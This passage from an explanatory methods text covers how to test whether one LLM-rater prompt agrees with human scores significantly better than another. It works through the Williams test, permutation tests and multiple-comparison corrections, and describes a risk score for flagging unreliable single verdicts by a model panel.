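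The researcher should then compare the text-level correlation, the mean error and the ranking of systems, because an addition to the prompt can improve one of these and worsen another.

If the addition improves only the error, a simple correction for harshness could work as well. To check, the researcher can measure the model's average bias on the fitting sample, subtract it from the model's scores, and see whether the addition still has an advantage on the test sample.

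The number of human ratings also matters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item are too few. This applies to ratings from the human team and from each model.

### The Williams test

Two prompts' correlations with human scores are not independent, because both use the same texts and the same human scores. The Williams test takes this into account. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, advised using it to compare automatic measures, and Chhun and colleagues followed them. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two prompts' correlations with the human scores, $r_{AB}$ the correlation between the prompts' own scores, and $n$ the number of texts. Then

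$$t = \frac{(r_A - r_B)\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_A+r_B)^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_A^2 - r_B^2 - r_{AB}^2 + 2\,r_A r_B r_{AB}$$

The result is compared with a $t$ distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. For samples of 100 or more, a difference is significant at the 5% level when $|t|$ is above about 1.97.

Suppose that a prompt with guidelines reaches a correlation of 0.45, the same prompt without them reaches 0.38, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.80. Then $K$ is 0.287.

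| Texts | Numerator | Denominator | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.934 | 0.766 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 1.624 | 0.761 | 2.13 | 0.03 |

The same gain is significant only in the larger sample. Even with 300 texts, a test would detect the difference only a little more than half the time if the true correlations were 0.45 and 0.38. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 510 texts.

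The value of $t$ depends strongly on $r_{AB}$, the correlation between the two prompts' scores. With 300 texts, $t$ would be only 1.4 if $r_{AB}$ were 0.50, but 4.3 if it were 0.95. Two prompts that produce nearly the same scores share most of their random error, so a small difference between them is more informative. A test that treated the prompts' correlations with the human ratings as independent would give about 1.0 in the worked example and miss the difference.

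The formula can also help in deciding whether to add raters or texts. Suppose that each human score in this example is the average of three ratings, and that these averages have a reliability of 0.48, as for relevance in HANNA. Doubling the number of raters would raise both correlations and increase $t$ from 2.1 to about 2.6. Doubling the number of texts would require the same total number of ratings but increase $t$ to about 3.0.

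Small samples can detect only very large differences. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* offers a real case, with 40 dialogues.

In this 2026 paper, a rater model's correlation of 0.487 with human scores was only just significantly higher than BLEU's 0.081 (p = 0.04), and the difference between correlations of 0.309 and 0.149 was not significant. Large differences can also fail to reach significance when prompts are used to rank systems. With ten systems, if two prompts have correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 with human scores and 0.85 with each other, $t$ is about 1.1, below the 2.36 needed for significance.

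### Limits of the test and an alternative

The Williams test was designed for Pearson's $r$, as *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) points out. Chhun and colleagues applied it to Kendall's $\tau$, so their p-values are approximate. For Spearman's correlation, *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) uses the Meng-Rosenthal-Rubin test, which, like the Williams test, accounts for the two correlations sharing the same human scores.

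The Williams test also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which ratings from 1 to 5 do not. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, checked how much this matters for summaries. They compared ROUGE with a deliberately damaged version that read only some of each summary's words. When they compared rankings of 16 systems, the Williams test practically never detected that the intact version was better. They recommend a permutation test, which had the most power in their simulations and works with any correlation coefficient:

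1. Standardize both prompts' scores, so that each set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each text, swap the two prompts' scores with a probability of one half.
3. Recalculate the difference between the two correlations with the human scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

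If the prompts are equally good, swapping their scores should make no systematic difference. When each request has several stories, a researcher can swap all the scores for a request together, because those stories are not fully independent.

Deutsch and colleagues also calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling the systems and articles in their data. For one version of ROUGE on SummEval, the margin of error for the system-level $\tau$ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Resampling only the articles made the margins far too narrow. On one collection, intervals that should have contained the correlation for new systems and articles 95% of the time did so only 68% of the time.

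Testing six criteria, as on HANNA, requires a further correction. If an addition had no effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would come out significant 26% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by six, to 0.008, so the p-value of 0.03 in the worked example would no longer pass. Chhun and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.008, the second smallest with 0.017, and so on up to 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 could pass only if most of the other criteria also had low p-values.

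### Raters that repeat themselves but disagree with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale of 0 to 100, three times each. The nine human annotators agreed almost perfectly.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's $r$ with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
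| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama repeated itself more often and was further from the human scores. Both models gave scores that were far too high, and averaging three runs could do little to correct this because the runs were nearly identical. Agreement also varied widely by type of question, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 for factual questions but only 0.16 and 0.13 for writing.

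The paper concludes that Qwen agrees better with people. The errors clearly support this because their margins don't overlap, but the correlations don't. The two models' scores correlate at 0.531, which gives a Williams $t$ of about 1.2, the same as in the example with 100 texts. Both raters were small, older models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Which single verdicts can be trusted?

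All of these measures describe a rater's average performance. A researcher who uses a model to pick the best draft also needs to know which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this without human labels. They start with a panel of models that choose between two answers by majority vote, and look for three warning signs:

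- The panel as a whole does not clearly favor either answer.
- Individual models are unsure, or their choices don't fit what the other models' choices predict.
- The choices change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the rubric.

They express each sign as a value between 0 and 1, according to how a case ranks among other cases. With $z_U$, $z_C$ and $z_S$ for the three signs, the risk score is

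$$1 - \big[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

In one case, the panel voted three to two for the wrong verdict, and the values of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 gave a risk of 0.79. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one extreme value is enough to raise the risk. In another case, all the models agreed on the wrong answer, but their preferences were so sensitive to changes in the prompt that the risk was 0.97.

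The next table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts on test cases not used to fit the method. The third column covers only the half of the verdicts with the least uncertainty in the panel's average probability. The last column covers only the half with the lowest risk score, a more complex measure.

| Collection | All verdicts | Least uncertain half | Lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
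| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| LLMBar | 37.1 | 29.0 | 23.8 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 |

Most of the benefit comes simply from setting uncertain cases aside. The full risk score adds 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and the LLMBar and LLMEval² results come from only 83 and 40 test cases per trial, respectively. The score's clearest advantage is on verdicts that at least 80% of the models agreed on. For these, it distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones better than the simpler measures did in all five collections.

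On Chatbot Arena, almost a fifth of the lowest-risk verdicts were still wrong. Some of these errors may reflect individual taste, because each verdict there is checked against one user's preference. Models can also share a bias that none of the three signs reveals.

None of the five collections consists of story ratings, and the method works with choices between two texts. For scores given to single stories, a researcher could use the third sign by having the model rate each story again with reworded guidelines. People would then rate the stories whose scores change most, along with a sample of those whose scores stay stable, to check whether stable scores are more accurate.
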